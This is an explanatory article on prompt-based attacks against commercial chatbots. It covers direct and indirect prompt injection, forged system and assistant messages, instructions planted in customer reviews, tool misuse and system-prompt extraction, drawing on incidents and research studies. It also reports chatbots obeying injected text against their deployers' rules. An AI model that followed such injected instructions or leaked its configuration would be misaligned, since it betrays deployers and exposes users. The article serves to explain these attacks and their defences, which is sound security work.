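# Prompt-based attacks on commercial chatbots: leaked instructions, misused integrations, stolen accounts and fraud

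## How a commercial chatbot works and what counts as a prompt-based attack

A prompt-based attack uses ordinary text to make a chatbot act against the wishes of the company that runs it or the interests of its users. The attacker may type the text into the chat window or leave it somewhere the chatbot will read later, such as a product review or an email. These attacks date from 2022, when companies were starting to build products on large language models (LLMs). LLMs, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, write by predicting one small piece of text after another.

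The damage depends a good deal on what the chatbot can access. If a shop's chatbot can only talk about opening hours, the worst outcome is probably embarrassment for the shop. If the shop also connects it to mailboxes, customer records or account settings, an attacker can use a similar trick to expose private data, send messages in somebody else's name or lock a customer out of an account.

### One request, from browser to log

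Suppose a customer types "where is my order?" into an online shop's chat window. The shop is the deployer, the company that offers the chatbot to its customers. It usually rents the model from a model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Smaller sites often also use a plugin vendor, which sells ready-made chat software. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues examined 17 such plugins in *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) and found two arrangements. In the first, the website's own server contacts the model provider, using an access key that the deployer pays for. In the second, the vendor's server sits between the website and the model provider, and the vendor manages keys, settings and logs for a periodic fee.

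Either way, the browser sends the customer's question to a server, which includes it in a much longer input for the model. The input starts with the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions, which the customer normally never sees. These give the shop's name, the tone to take, the subjects to decline and when to hand over to an employee. The conversation so far comes next, because the model retains nothing between requests and the software has to supply the earlier messages each time. Kaya and colleagues found plugins that keep this history on a server, in the model provider's storage or in the customer's own browser, which sends it back with every new message. The choice affects security because visitors can alter anything their own browser sends.

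The server may also add documents to the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the shop's texts for passages that match the question (here, perhaps, the page on delivery times) and adds them. Some plugins skip the search and copy in a whole document. The prompt for a four-word question may then be several pages long.

The model still has no information about where the parcel is, but it can produce a short structured request instead of a reply, naming a tool and the values to pass to it. A tool is a function outside the model. Here it is an order lookup, and the value is an order number. The shop's software runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation, and the model runs again on the updated text. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, this loop continues until the model produces a message that ends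 its turn. The customer then reads that the parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday.

The software writes a log as it runs. If the log holds only the customer's questions and the chatbot's answers, without the retrieved passages and tool calls, someone who later investigates an odd reply may be unable to trace where it came from.

### Whom each party has to trust

The deployer trusts the model provider to run the model it advertises and to protect the text it receives. It also trusts the plugin vendor, if there is one, to assemble the prompt correctly. The provider sees very little of what happens on the deployer's side. OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of messages, including replies attributed to the model that no model wrote. Its models cannot detect whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

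The user trusts the deployer to answer correctly and to keep the conversation private. The user is usually also the account owner, the person to whom the order or mailbox belongs. But a stranger can also discuss the account with the chatbot, a case that is easy to overlook when designing one. The owner then has no part in the conversation and depends entirely on the deployer's checks.

The last party is whoever wrote the outside content, such as a reviewer, an email sender or a web page owner. Nobody in the arrangement has decided to trust this person, but their words can still end up in the same prompt as the shop's instructions.

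### Authentication and authorization

Before the chatbot tells anyone about an order, the request has to pass two checks, which security engineers treat separately. Authentication establishes who is making the request. A customer might sign in with a password, or a guest might give an order number and the email address used at checkout. Authorization decides whether that person may have the requested action carried out.

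A customer who signs in to her own account has passed authentication, but the shop should still refuse to tell her about a neighbour's parcel. Permission can also depend on the action. The shop may show her a delivery date after a simple sign-in but require fresh confirmation before it changes the address or sends a refund to a different card.

With a chatbot, the deployer also has to decide where to put these checks. The deployer could use the system prompt to instruct the model to discuss orders only with their owners, and leave it to infer from the conversation who the owner is. A stranger might then get the information with one convincing lie. Alternatively, the order lookup could take the customer's identity from the signed-in session and return only that customer's orders, whatever order number the model passes along. A stranger could still deceive the model, but wouldn't get another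 customer's orders this way, because nothing typed into the chat changes the session.

### Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

Providers do try to keep the shop's words distinct from everyone else's. Each message carries a role, a label that identifies the source of the text. Kaya and colleagues describe the usual roles as system, assistant (the model's own replies), user and tool. Providers train their models to give the deployer's system prompt priority over user messages, tool results and retrieved content. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy.

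OpenAI's 2025 ranking has more steps. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Below them are system-level rules, which only OpenAI can supply, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Guidelines, the defaults that context alone can displace, come under those. Tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages and any quoted or untrusted text have no authority. (The vocabulary is a nuisance here. OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages and calls the deployer's instructions "developer" messages, while Kaya and colleagues use "system" for what the deployer writes. The term "system prompt" follows that second usage.)

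The model can still use text that has no authority as information. If the order lookup returns a delivery date, the model should report it. If the result also contains a request to issue a refund, the model should treat that request as data and not act on it, unless someone with authority has told it to act on such requests.

OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026, and regrouped the guidance around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The ranking is broadly the same. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old.

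The hierarchy has two weak points. First, the application sets the role labels and the model does not check them, so software that puts a stranger's text under the wrong label gives that text the label's authority. Second, the model learns to follow the ranking through training, and it can fail to do so. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

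### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and social engineering

Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported the underlying weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, calling it "command injection". That September, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) discussed examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. In these, GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, was told to translate text but instead obeyed a command in that text. Willison called this "prompt injection", the name that stuck, and showed that the same method could make the model print its own instructions. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), an early academic paper on the subject, distinguished attacks that divert a model to another goal from attacks that leak its prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) then described attacks through outside content that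 an application reads. Providers have long since replaced the models in these demonstrations, which now matter mainly for their ideas.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its deployer's instructions. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in content the model reads. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses the model provider's own limits, such as a refusal to help with weapons. Kaya and colleagues distinguish the two by the parties involved. A jailbreak needs only a provider and an untrusted user, while prompt injection involves a trusted provider, a trusted deployer and an untrusted third party, which is either the user or an outside source.

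An injected request can be harmless in itself. For example, it is normal to ask a general assistant to write a short program, but a shop's chatbot instructed to discuss only the shop's products would break its instructions by writing one.

Social engineering means deceiving someone about who you are, or why you are asking, to get something you are not entitled to. It is older than chatbots, and the classic target is an employee on the telephone, but an attacker can tell a chatbot the same false story.

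| Kind of attack | Whose rule the text breaks | Who supplies the text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The deployer's | The user |
| Indirect prompt injection | The deployer's, often at the user's expense | An author of outside content |
| Jailbreak | The model provider's | Usually the user |
| Social engineering | Usually the deployer's rule on who may have what | Someone with a false identity or story |

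The rows overlap. A user who poses as the shop's manager to get a discount is using social engineering to carry out a direct prompt injection, and a single message might target both the deployer's rules and the provider's.

Some attacks do not fit the injection rows well. For example, a chatbot's instructions might let it reset an account's password for anyone who supplies the username, so a stranger could take over the account. This attack doesn't make the model depart from its instructions, so it is not prompt injection under the definition above. The fault is the missing authorization check, and a model with perfect resistance to injection would make the same mistake.

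### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A poorly written website pastes whatever a visitor enters as a username into the middle of a command. A visitor who enters a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it, and may be able to read or delete everything stored there. Applications built on GPT-3 similarly joined the user's text to a prewritten string.

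Databases can prevent injection with parameterised queries, in which the programmer sends the command with a slot in it and supplies a value, such as a username, separately. The database engine treats whatever fills the slot as data, so no choice of characters can turn it into a command. Willison at first hoped language models could work similarly, with one input for instructions and others for data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate fields for instruction and input, but injection through the input field still worked.

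In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), published four days after the original post, Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to the new attack. In an April 2023 update to the original post, he called separate parameters for prompts "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the existing architecture.

The fullest explanation of why the comparison fails is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on December 8, 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, warns that security staff who know SQL injection well tend to assume prompt injection can be fixed in the same way. A database handles commands and stored values differently, so engineers can enforce that distinction. In a language model, David C argues, "there is only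 ever 'next token'". A token is a word or part of a word. The system prompt, the customer's question and the retrieved review all become tokens in one sequence, role labels included, and the model predicts what should follow.

Developers can train a model to favour instructions over text in the data that looks like an instruction, mark the data more clearly, or try to detect attacks before they reach the model. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. They make attacks harder but still possible, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

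An alternative is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with more authority than its user that is led to use that authority on the user's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view they should assume that a language model will sometimes be confused and limit the damage it can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong choice.

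Models have become much harder to fool since 2022. OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, published in July 2026, reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that those tests no longer find much wrong. A deployer who moves from an old model to a current one benefits from this progress. But models still have to be tested for new weaknesses, and OpenAI responded to the saturated tests by training an automated attacker to look for weaknesses they had missed. A parameterised query doesn't need repeated attacks to check whether a username will count as a command, because it treats the username as data by design.

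David C is also concerned because of the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few had defences. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to their products at a similar stage in understanding the risks.

### Trying the definitions on real cases

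A product review that contains an instruction is the easiest case to classify, as indirect prompt injection. Kaya and colleagues describe how such an attack would work. Someone posts the review on a shop's website, and the chatbot plugin copies the page into its document store. When another customer later asks an ordinary question about the product, the chatbot retrieves the review and the model follows the instruction inside it. The customer who asked has done nothing wrong and may be harmed by the answer.

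The chatbot has no safeguard that separates the shop's own text from text that strangers wrote on the same page. If the review had contained no instruction, only a false claim that the shop accepts returns for a year, a chatbot that repeated it would be passing on bad information from an unreliable source. A filter that looks for instructions would not catch the claim.

The car dealer's chatbot is harder to classify. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville in California when he noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. He asked it to write computer code, and it did. After his screenshots spread, other people tried to make the chatbot misbehave. One of them, Chris Bakke, got it to accept an offer of $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe,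 which has a starting list price of $58,195 according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. Similar incidents happened at other dealers with the same software.

Bakke's exchange was direct prompt injection because he supplied the text himself and it overrode the dealer's commercial interest. It was not a jailbreak, because OpenAI does not forbid its models to produce computer code or an unrealistic price. The wider episode also involved social engineering. The Decoder, another technology site, reports that some users pretended to be the dealership's manager.

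White's request is harder to classify. He used no trick, and the public accounts do not reproduce the system prompt, which would show whether the chatbot departed from its instructions. Business Insider saw some of the logs and found that the chatbot often refused such requests and insisted on talking about cars. This suggests that it had been told to keep to that subject but did so inconsistently.

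The incident did little harm. Business Insider noted that the one-dollar offer was not legally binding, and Aharon Horwitz, chief executive of the chatbot's vendor, Fullpath, said the chatbot had disclosed no confidential dealership data. The chatbot lacked dependable limits on the subjects it would discuss and the prices it would agree to. Fullpath received an automatic alert about unusual traffic, and its staff shut the chatbot down on that dealer's site.

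Horwitz (2023), in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, says that people made 3,000 attempts to get the chatbot to say silly things and that 99 percent failed. The post, which also advertises a free trial, announces new measures to prevent a repeat but doesn't describe them. Business Insider saw logs that support the claim of many refusals but don't confirm the percentage. If these figures are right, about 30 attempts succeeded. Those were enough to bring a weekend of ridicule, and they would have been much more serious if the chatbot had been able to sign contracts.

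*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, involved no attack. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that travellers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the journey. Its reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt booked the flights and applied for the refund, but did not get it.

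Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so it is unclear whether it used a language model.

Moffatt broke no rules and deceived no one, so none of the four terms applies. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. In February 2023, a representative had told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

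An ordinary chatbot mistake can closely resemble an attack, as a 2026 dispute in Toronto shows. A customer asked BMW Toronto about selling back his car, and the dealership's chatbot, "Quinn", offered him $27,162.79. The dealership explained that the chatbot had confused what he still owed on his loan with what the dealership would pay, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026). The Autopian, a car news site, adds that he countered with $28,000 and that the chatbot reportedly called it reasonable. Asking for a bit more is normal when selling a car, however. An employee noticed and withdrew the offer, but the dealership later honoured it after media scrutiny, according to the OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026).

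This case differs from Watsonville in what the customer did, though both involve a car dealer, a chatbot and a price the dealer never meant to agree to. That difference probably matters in law as well as in the choice of remedy. To win, Moffatt had to show that relying on the chatbot's answer was reasonable. Someone who has steered a chatbot into offering a new car for a dollar would have a hard time showing that.

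## Forged messages and untrusted web pages: a study of chatbots on 10,000 websites

The people who teased the Watsonville chatbot could only type into its chat window, so the model received their words as user messages. On thousands of other websites in 2024, visitors could also add messages that appeared to come from the deployer or the chatbot itself. This undermines the instruction hierarchy, which relies on correct role labels.

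Wallace, Xiao, Leike and colleagues proposed that hierarchy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the models of the time to a computer that gives every program full control. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), current work still assigns trust by fixed role labels. Correct labels are not enough, because models also judge who is speaking by how the text sounds, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026).

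In a November 2025 paper, Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, measured how often chatbot plugins get the labels wrong and how much this helps an attacker.

### Which chatbots they studied

Seven of the 17 plugins work only with WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites. The other ten are commercial products that work on any site. The researchers looked for sites using the plugins by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the traces each plugin leaves in a page's code. They found 10,417 such sites in the August 2024 archive and 17,474 in the April 2025 archive.

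Many of these sites had no working chatbot. The researchers visited 200 of them in September 2024 and got an answer from 125. Some of the rest had used up their OpenAI quota. The counts below are of sites, so they overstate the number of working chatbots. The sites include local governments, universities and international airports as well as small shops.

The researchers left out Zendesk, Intercom and Tidio, which cost more and which they considered less prone to these faults. The results are therefore good evidence about the cheap chatbot plugins that small organisations install, but weak evidence about a bank's chatbot.

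### Conversation history that a visitor can edit

Eight of the 17 plugins let the visitor's browser supply the conversation history and did not check whether anyone had changed it. About 8,000 sites used these plugins in August 2024. A visitor could rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies or add messages that nobody had sent. Seven of the eight accepted forged messages in both the system and assistant roles, and the eighth accepted them only in the assistant role.

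The model receives a forged system message as a further instruction from the deployer, alongside the real system prompt. A forged assistant message adds a reply the chatbot never gave, so the model continues a conversation in which it seems to have already agreed to something. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) describes the same weakness in many other AI systems, but not in Copilot or ChatGPT, which keep the conversation history on their own servers.

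The deployer was unlikely to notice forged messages, because none of the eight plugins showed them in its dashboard. With three of the plugins, the deployer could have found them by checking the model provider's records.

To test how much forgery helped on live sites, the researchers tried to extract system prompts from 300 randomly chosen chatbots that used the most popular plugin, which the paper anonymizes as P1. Asking for the system prompt worked in 1 percent of cases, a forged system message in 56 percent, and a forged assistant message in 55 percent. In total, 219 chatbots, or 73 percent, revealed their prompts. The total is higher than for either forgery alone because only one of the two worked on about a third of the 300.

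The researchers couldn't check the extracted prompts against the originals. They counted a reply as a leak if it contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot, and a model could have made those up. Invention is unlikely to explain most of the results, because 76 percent of the extracted prompts were near-copies of known templates, mainly P1's own, and 31 percent were exact copies.

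For the same reason, most of the leaks did little harm. Deployers had typically added a name for the chatbot, some contact details or a preferred tone, none of it sensitive. The loss of control is more serious. About 97 percent of the extracted prompts included instructions to decline questions outside the chatbot's job, and the forged messages had bypassed those instructions.

About 5 percent of the prompts also told the chatbot to collect names or contact details. The shop, the model provider and the plugin vendor all receive this information. Sharing it may break data protection law, and a shop owner who copied a template may never have thought about that.

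### Customer reviews in the chatbot's knowledge base

The second weakness, which requires no forgery, lies in how plugins fill a chatbot's knowledge base, the store of text that it searches for answers. Fifteen of the plugins can do this automatically by copying the visible text of the deployer's website, and many copy it again at intervals to keep the answers current. In the researchers' tests, all 15 also copied text that strangers had written, such as customer reviews.

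The plugin must then give the retrieved text a role. The tool role is the safest choice because it carries the least authority. Only one plugin used it, and that plugin relied on OpenAI's own retrieval service. Three plugins inserted the text as user messages, four as assistant messages and seven as system messages. On a site with one of those seven, a customer's review could reach the model with the same authority as the shop's instructions. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, warns against putting untrusted text in developer messages because this gives an attacker the most control.

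Unlike a forged history, which affects the forger's own conversation, a planted review can affect other customers until someone finds and removes it. Finding it is hard because only two of the 15 plugins showed the deployer which passages the chatbot had retrieved.

To avoid planting anything on a real site, the researchers looked for chatbots that were already reading reviews. They picked 100 online shops that used P1. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. When the researchers asked those 36 chatbots about particular customers' complaints, 13 replied with details from the reviews.

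That is 13 percent of all the shops, but more than a third of those that displayed reviews. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions, several chatbots refused to discuss customers, and outside text can also enter through guest posts or support forums. A chatbot that can repeat a review will not necessarily obey an instruction inside one, so the researchers needed their own shop to test how often it would.

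### More chatbots with tools

When the study began in mid-2024, most website chatbots could only produce text. P1 added support for tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 P1 chatbots that used them. Of these, 43 could search the web, 40 could book appointments, and 10 could post notifications to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Another 42 had tools that their deployers had built.

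The researchers learned this without speaking to the chatbots, because P1 exposed details of the active tools in the web page's code, where an attacker could also have read them. The descriptions of the custom tools suggested order lookups, database access, email writing and even password recovery. Nobody outside those companies knows what checks protect these tools, and the researchers didn't probe them because they feared triggering real actions. They expect custom tools to be at least as vulnerable as the standard ones they tested, which seems plausible but is a guess.

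### The controlled experiment

The imitation shop used 35 product pages from Nalgene, which makes water bottles. Its chatbot ran in turn on 11 models: five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google. The attacker had one of three aims:

- to obtain the system prompt
- to make the chatbot write a computer program, an unrelated task for which the shop would have to pay
- to misuse the notification tool, so that a link of the attacker's choosing appeared in a channel that the whole company could read

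The researchers sent the attacker's text as a user message, a forged assistant message or a forged system message. They also tested three versions of the system prompt. The loosest made the chatbot a helpful sales agent with no firm limits. The second added a rule against tasks unrelated to its role, and the strictest also explicitly banned programming. The first two came from templates common on live sites. The researchers ran each combination ten times and counted the successes.

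| Attacker's aim | System prompt | User message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt extraction | Loose | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Prompt extraction | Strict | 0 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Prompt extraction | Strictest | 0.1 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Unrelated task | Loose | 1.0 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| Unrelated task | Strict | 0 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Unrelated task | Strictest | 0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
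| Tool misuse | Loose | 3.7 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Tool misuse | Strict | 3.8 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Tool misuse | Strictest | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.0 |

*Average number of successful attacks in ten runs, from Kaya and colleagues.*

The last column covers only OpenAI's models because Anthropic and Google allowed just one system message per conversation. Among OpenAI's models, forged system messages did better than forged assistant messages at tool misuse in all nine rows. They look weaker in the table because the last column leaves out the other companies' models.

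For the first two aims, the labels made a large difference. Against a strict system prompt, an attacker who could send only user messages almost never succeeded, but one who could forge a system message obtained the system prompt in six out of ten runs. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to providers' training examples, in which a user tries to override the system prompt and the model refuses. An instruction with the system label doesn't match those examples, so the model is less likely to refuse it.

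Stricter system prompts made chatbots less likely to perform unrelated tasks. Even with a forged system message, the success rate for programming requests fell from 98% to 24% when the system prompt specifically prohibited programming. But the deployer has to guess which task an attacker will want.

A stricter system prompt did not, however, reduce tool misuse by an attacker who used ordinary user messages. The attacker succeeded in just under 40% of runs with each prompt, probably because sending notifications was part of the chatbot's job. The system prompt told the chatbot to refuse unrelated tasks, but the attack changed only the destination and content of a notification it was allowed to send. The rules on destination and content were in separate tool instructions, which the researchers had left close to P1's defaults. An attacker who can replace those instructions does not need to defeat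 the rest of the system prompt.

With forged messages, tool misuse became more common as the system prompt became stricter, sometimes sharply. Against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a forged system message succeeded in none of ten attempts with the loose prompt and in all ten with the strict one. It is not clear why.

The average of just under four also hides a split between the models. All three Google models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku misused the tool every time an ordinary user message told them to, while the other seven almost never did. For this attack, the deployer's choice of model mattered far more than the wording of the system prompt. But no provider was the safest at everything. Anthropic's models were better at resisting prompt extraction and unrelated tasks, and OpenAI's at resisting tool misuse.

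The researchers deliberately used simple attacks, to measure the effect of the plugins rather than invent new methods. They wrote five versions of each attack and kept the most effective, but a determined attacker would probably do better. However, providers have since replaced the models with ones that are harder to fool, so the 2025 percentages shouldn't be used to judge a chatbot today. The difference in results between true and false labels may remain in the newer models, because a forged label avoids the resistance that models learn in training, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

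### A comment planted on a product page

In another test, the attacker was a rival company, not the customer. A comment on one of the bottle pages contained an instruction to search the web for a competing brand. The attack succeeded if the chatbot ran that search and showed the links when a customer asked about the bottle. The researchers used the same 11 models and three system prompts, and varied how the software inserted the comment.

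When the retrieved text arrived in the tool role, the attack worked in about 10% of runs (6% to 13%, depending on the system prompt). When the software added the text to the end of the system prompt, as at least three of the plugins did, the attack worked in about 30% to 40% of runs. Putting tags around the text to mark it as data reduced the success rate on OpenAI's models but not on Google's.

Several of the more capable models did worse than smaller ones when the comment was in the system prompt. The small models GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku never ran the search, while o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 ran it in at least seven runs out of ten under every system prompt. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to the larger models being better at following instructions. A model that follows its system prompt more closely will also be more likely to follow a stranger's comment that the plugin has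 pasted there. Switching to a more capable model could therefore make a chatbot more vulnerable to this attack.

### What the plugin developers fixed

In October 2024 the researchers reported the forged-history flaw to the developers of all eight plugins. Four replied within three days. By December, the developer of P1, which accounted for about half of the affected sites, had moved message handling to the server and issued stricter templates that forbid programming.

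The developer of the second most popular plugin, P2, acknowledged the flaw but said that some customers' workflows depend on modifying messages. P2 now logs a warning when it detects a forged message, but still accepts the message. The other six plugins still had the flaw when the paper appeared. About 5,700 sites used the seven unrepaired plugins in April 2025.

The researchers also told the developers of P1 and P2 about the danger from reviews, and neither acted on it. P1's default tool instructions remained weak as well.

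Some of the other faults had nothing to do with language models. Four plugins sent the system prompt to the visitor's browser in plain text, and one of them promptly stopped doing so. Another plugin, used on more than 130 sites, exposed the deployer's secret key for OpenAI's service, which a stranger could use to run up usage at the deployer's expense. Its developer only partly fixed this, even after a second notice. The researchers also found live chatbots that gave out email addresses and details of past customer service conversations, because deployers had loaded this material into the knowledge base and the plugins could not filter it.

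Forged history has a dependable remedy, which Microsoft also recommends. The deployer or plugin vendor can keep the conversation on a server, where the visitor can't edit it, or have the server sign each genuine message by attaching a code computed from the message and a secret key. A visitor who changes a signed message can't produce the matching code without the key. Either method works equally well with any model.

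The paper also suggested Threads, an OpenAI service that stored conversations on the company's servers. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI closed the system that included Threads, and its *Assistants migration guide* directs developers to a replacement called Conversations.

There is no equally firm remedy for untrusted reviews. The researchers built a prototype, UGCBuster, that tries to keep such reviews out of the knowledge base. It groups a page's text by its position in the page's structure, then uses a language model to identify which groups look like visitors' contributions, based on signs such as usernames and timestamps. The deployer can then exclude those parts. On 30 pages from ten real shops, it found the right parts with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page. This is encouraging, although the sample is small.

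For tool misuse, the researchers had a language model add explicit rules against hijacking to the tool instructions. The notification tool, for example, was now to be used only with the channel and topics that the deployer had set. Successful attacks fell by 40 to 75 percent, a good result for a few added sentences, but the attackers in this test had not adapted to the new rules. The programme committee of the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the paper, raised the same concern about both prototypes and asked for tests against stronger attacks that adapt to the defence.

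## Revealing a chatbot's hidden instructions

Prompt extraction means getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt or other hidden configuration. Researchers have done this with most of the chatbots they have tested. The damage depends on what the prompt contains and whether the chatbot's security relies on keeping it hidden. Most of the system prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted from live websites were near-copies of a template, so their owners lost very little. Other deployers put far more into the prompt, and some consider it the most valuable part of their product.

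### What can leak

A chatbot's reply may reveal any text that the software puts in the model's input. This includes the deployer's instructions, retrieved documents, and descriptions of each tool's name, purpose and accepted values. If a developer has put a password or an access key in the prompt, that can leak too.

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) examines 407 system prompts from 62 companies, most of them leaked. A simple automatic classifier assigned 58 percent of the words to tools and procedures and about 5 percent to safety policy. It classified only 73 percent of a small sample correctly, so these figures are rough, but the gap is wide. The researchers conclude that a system prompt is closer to a configuration file than to a statement of values. They also scanned the prompts for credentials, but the four files flagged contained instructions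 about handling keys, not actual keys.

Developers on public chatbot platforms seem to be less careful. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Poe. Between 81 and 93.5 percent leaked their prompts, depending on the platform. All the leaked prompts showed how the application worked, and 4.7 percent also exposed private documents. Another 2.9 percent revealed the developer's personal details, in some cases a home address.

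Access secrets appeared in 1.6 percent of the leaked prompts, or about 17 applications. The developer of a popular travel planner, for example, had pasted the key for a mapping service into the prompt. All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports, and Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

### From Bing Chat to automated extraction

In February 2023, days after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine, users got it to reveal its instructions and its internal codename, Sydney. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the instructions were genuine. That November, OpenAI let subscribers build custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and uploaded files. People soon began collecting the instructions of other people's GPTs and posting them online.

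The early extractions were hard to verify unless the company confirmed them, because a language model can easily invent plausible instructions. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, therefore tested attacks on prompts they already knew. They sent up to 105 queries per prompt to 11 models. On average, they recovered at least 90 percent of the text for 68 to 95 percent of the prompts, depending on the model. An attack on one GPT-4 prompt cost less than a dollar.

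*PLeak* (2024) then automated the search for queries that extract hidden instructions. It tuned queries on a stand-in model with known prompts and sent the best ones to the real target, where they did better than handwritten queries. By January 2026 an AI agent could run the whole attack. In Zheng, Wu and colleagues' *Just Ask* (2026), a coding agent chose among 28 techniques, favouring those that had worked but also giving extra weight to those it had seldom tried. The researchers report success against all 41 models they tested, although this result depends heavily on how they defined success.

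### How researchers score an extraction

Zhang and colleagues used two measures. For an exact match, every sentence of the true prompt must appear word for word in the attacker's guess. For an approximate match, they find the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If *p* is the prompt, *g* the guess and LCS this longest common subsequence, the guess counts when

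|LCS(*p*, *g*)| / |*p*| ≥ 0.9.

GPT-4 leaked 86 percent of its prompts by the approximate measure but only 63 percent by the exact one.

Neither measure catches a good paraphrase, which may be just as useful to a competitor as the original wording. Later researchers therefore also ask another language model whether two texts mean the same, or convert both to lists of numbers called embeddings and calculate how similar these are. But similarity scores can mislead. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise coming events. A false version, which told the agent to refuse to do this, scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a correct version in a different format scored only 27.

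When the true prompt is unknown, researchers look for agreement between attempts. If different queries produce the same text, the model is less likely to have made it up. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to turn this agreement into a confidence estimate. When the estimate was at least 90 percent, the extraction was correct more than 90 percent of the time for most target models. Yang and colleagues checked with the developers where they could. Otherwise, they repeated a query ten times. If at least seven replies had consistent content, two researchers then had to agree that the prompt had leaked.

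Zheng and colleagues also relied on agreement between attempts, counting an extraction as successful if the average similarity was at least 0.7. In tests with known prompts, this score correlated closely with accuracy (0.94). Their success rate was 100 percent, but only 2 percent of the extractions were verbatim. Another 29 percent gave detailed rules, and 68 percent contained little more than the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless.

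Consistent answers can also be false. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of them never named the right one, whatever technique the agent tried. This is probably because their training data contained other models' output. The researchers also reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. A model reached this way may have no deployer's system prompt, but a consistent description of its trained behaviour could still pass the test.

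### Encoded requests and longer prompts

A model trained to refuse a direct request for its instructions may still comply when the request looks like a formatting task. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system prompts containing made-up secrets and kept the 46 that all seven models they tested protected from direct questions. They then asked the models, several of which were old, for the same information in various encoded forms.

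Structured file formats worked best. With one of them, GPT-4.1-mini leaked its instructions in 96 percent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 61 percent. Two kinds of symbol code worked in about 20 percent of cases at most. The judge, another language model, inflated these rates somewhat by counting any fragment or paraphrase as a leak. But every one of these prompts had passed the direct test, so a deployer who only asks a chatbot outright for its instructions will learn little about how well it resists leaking them.

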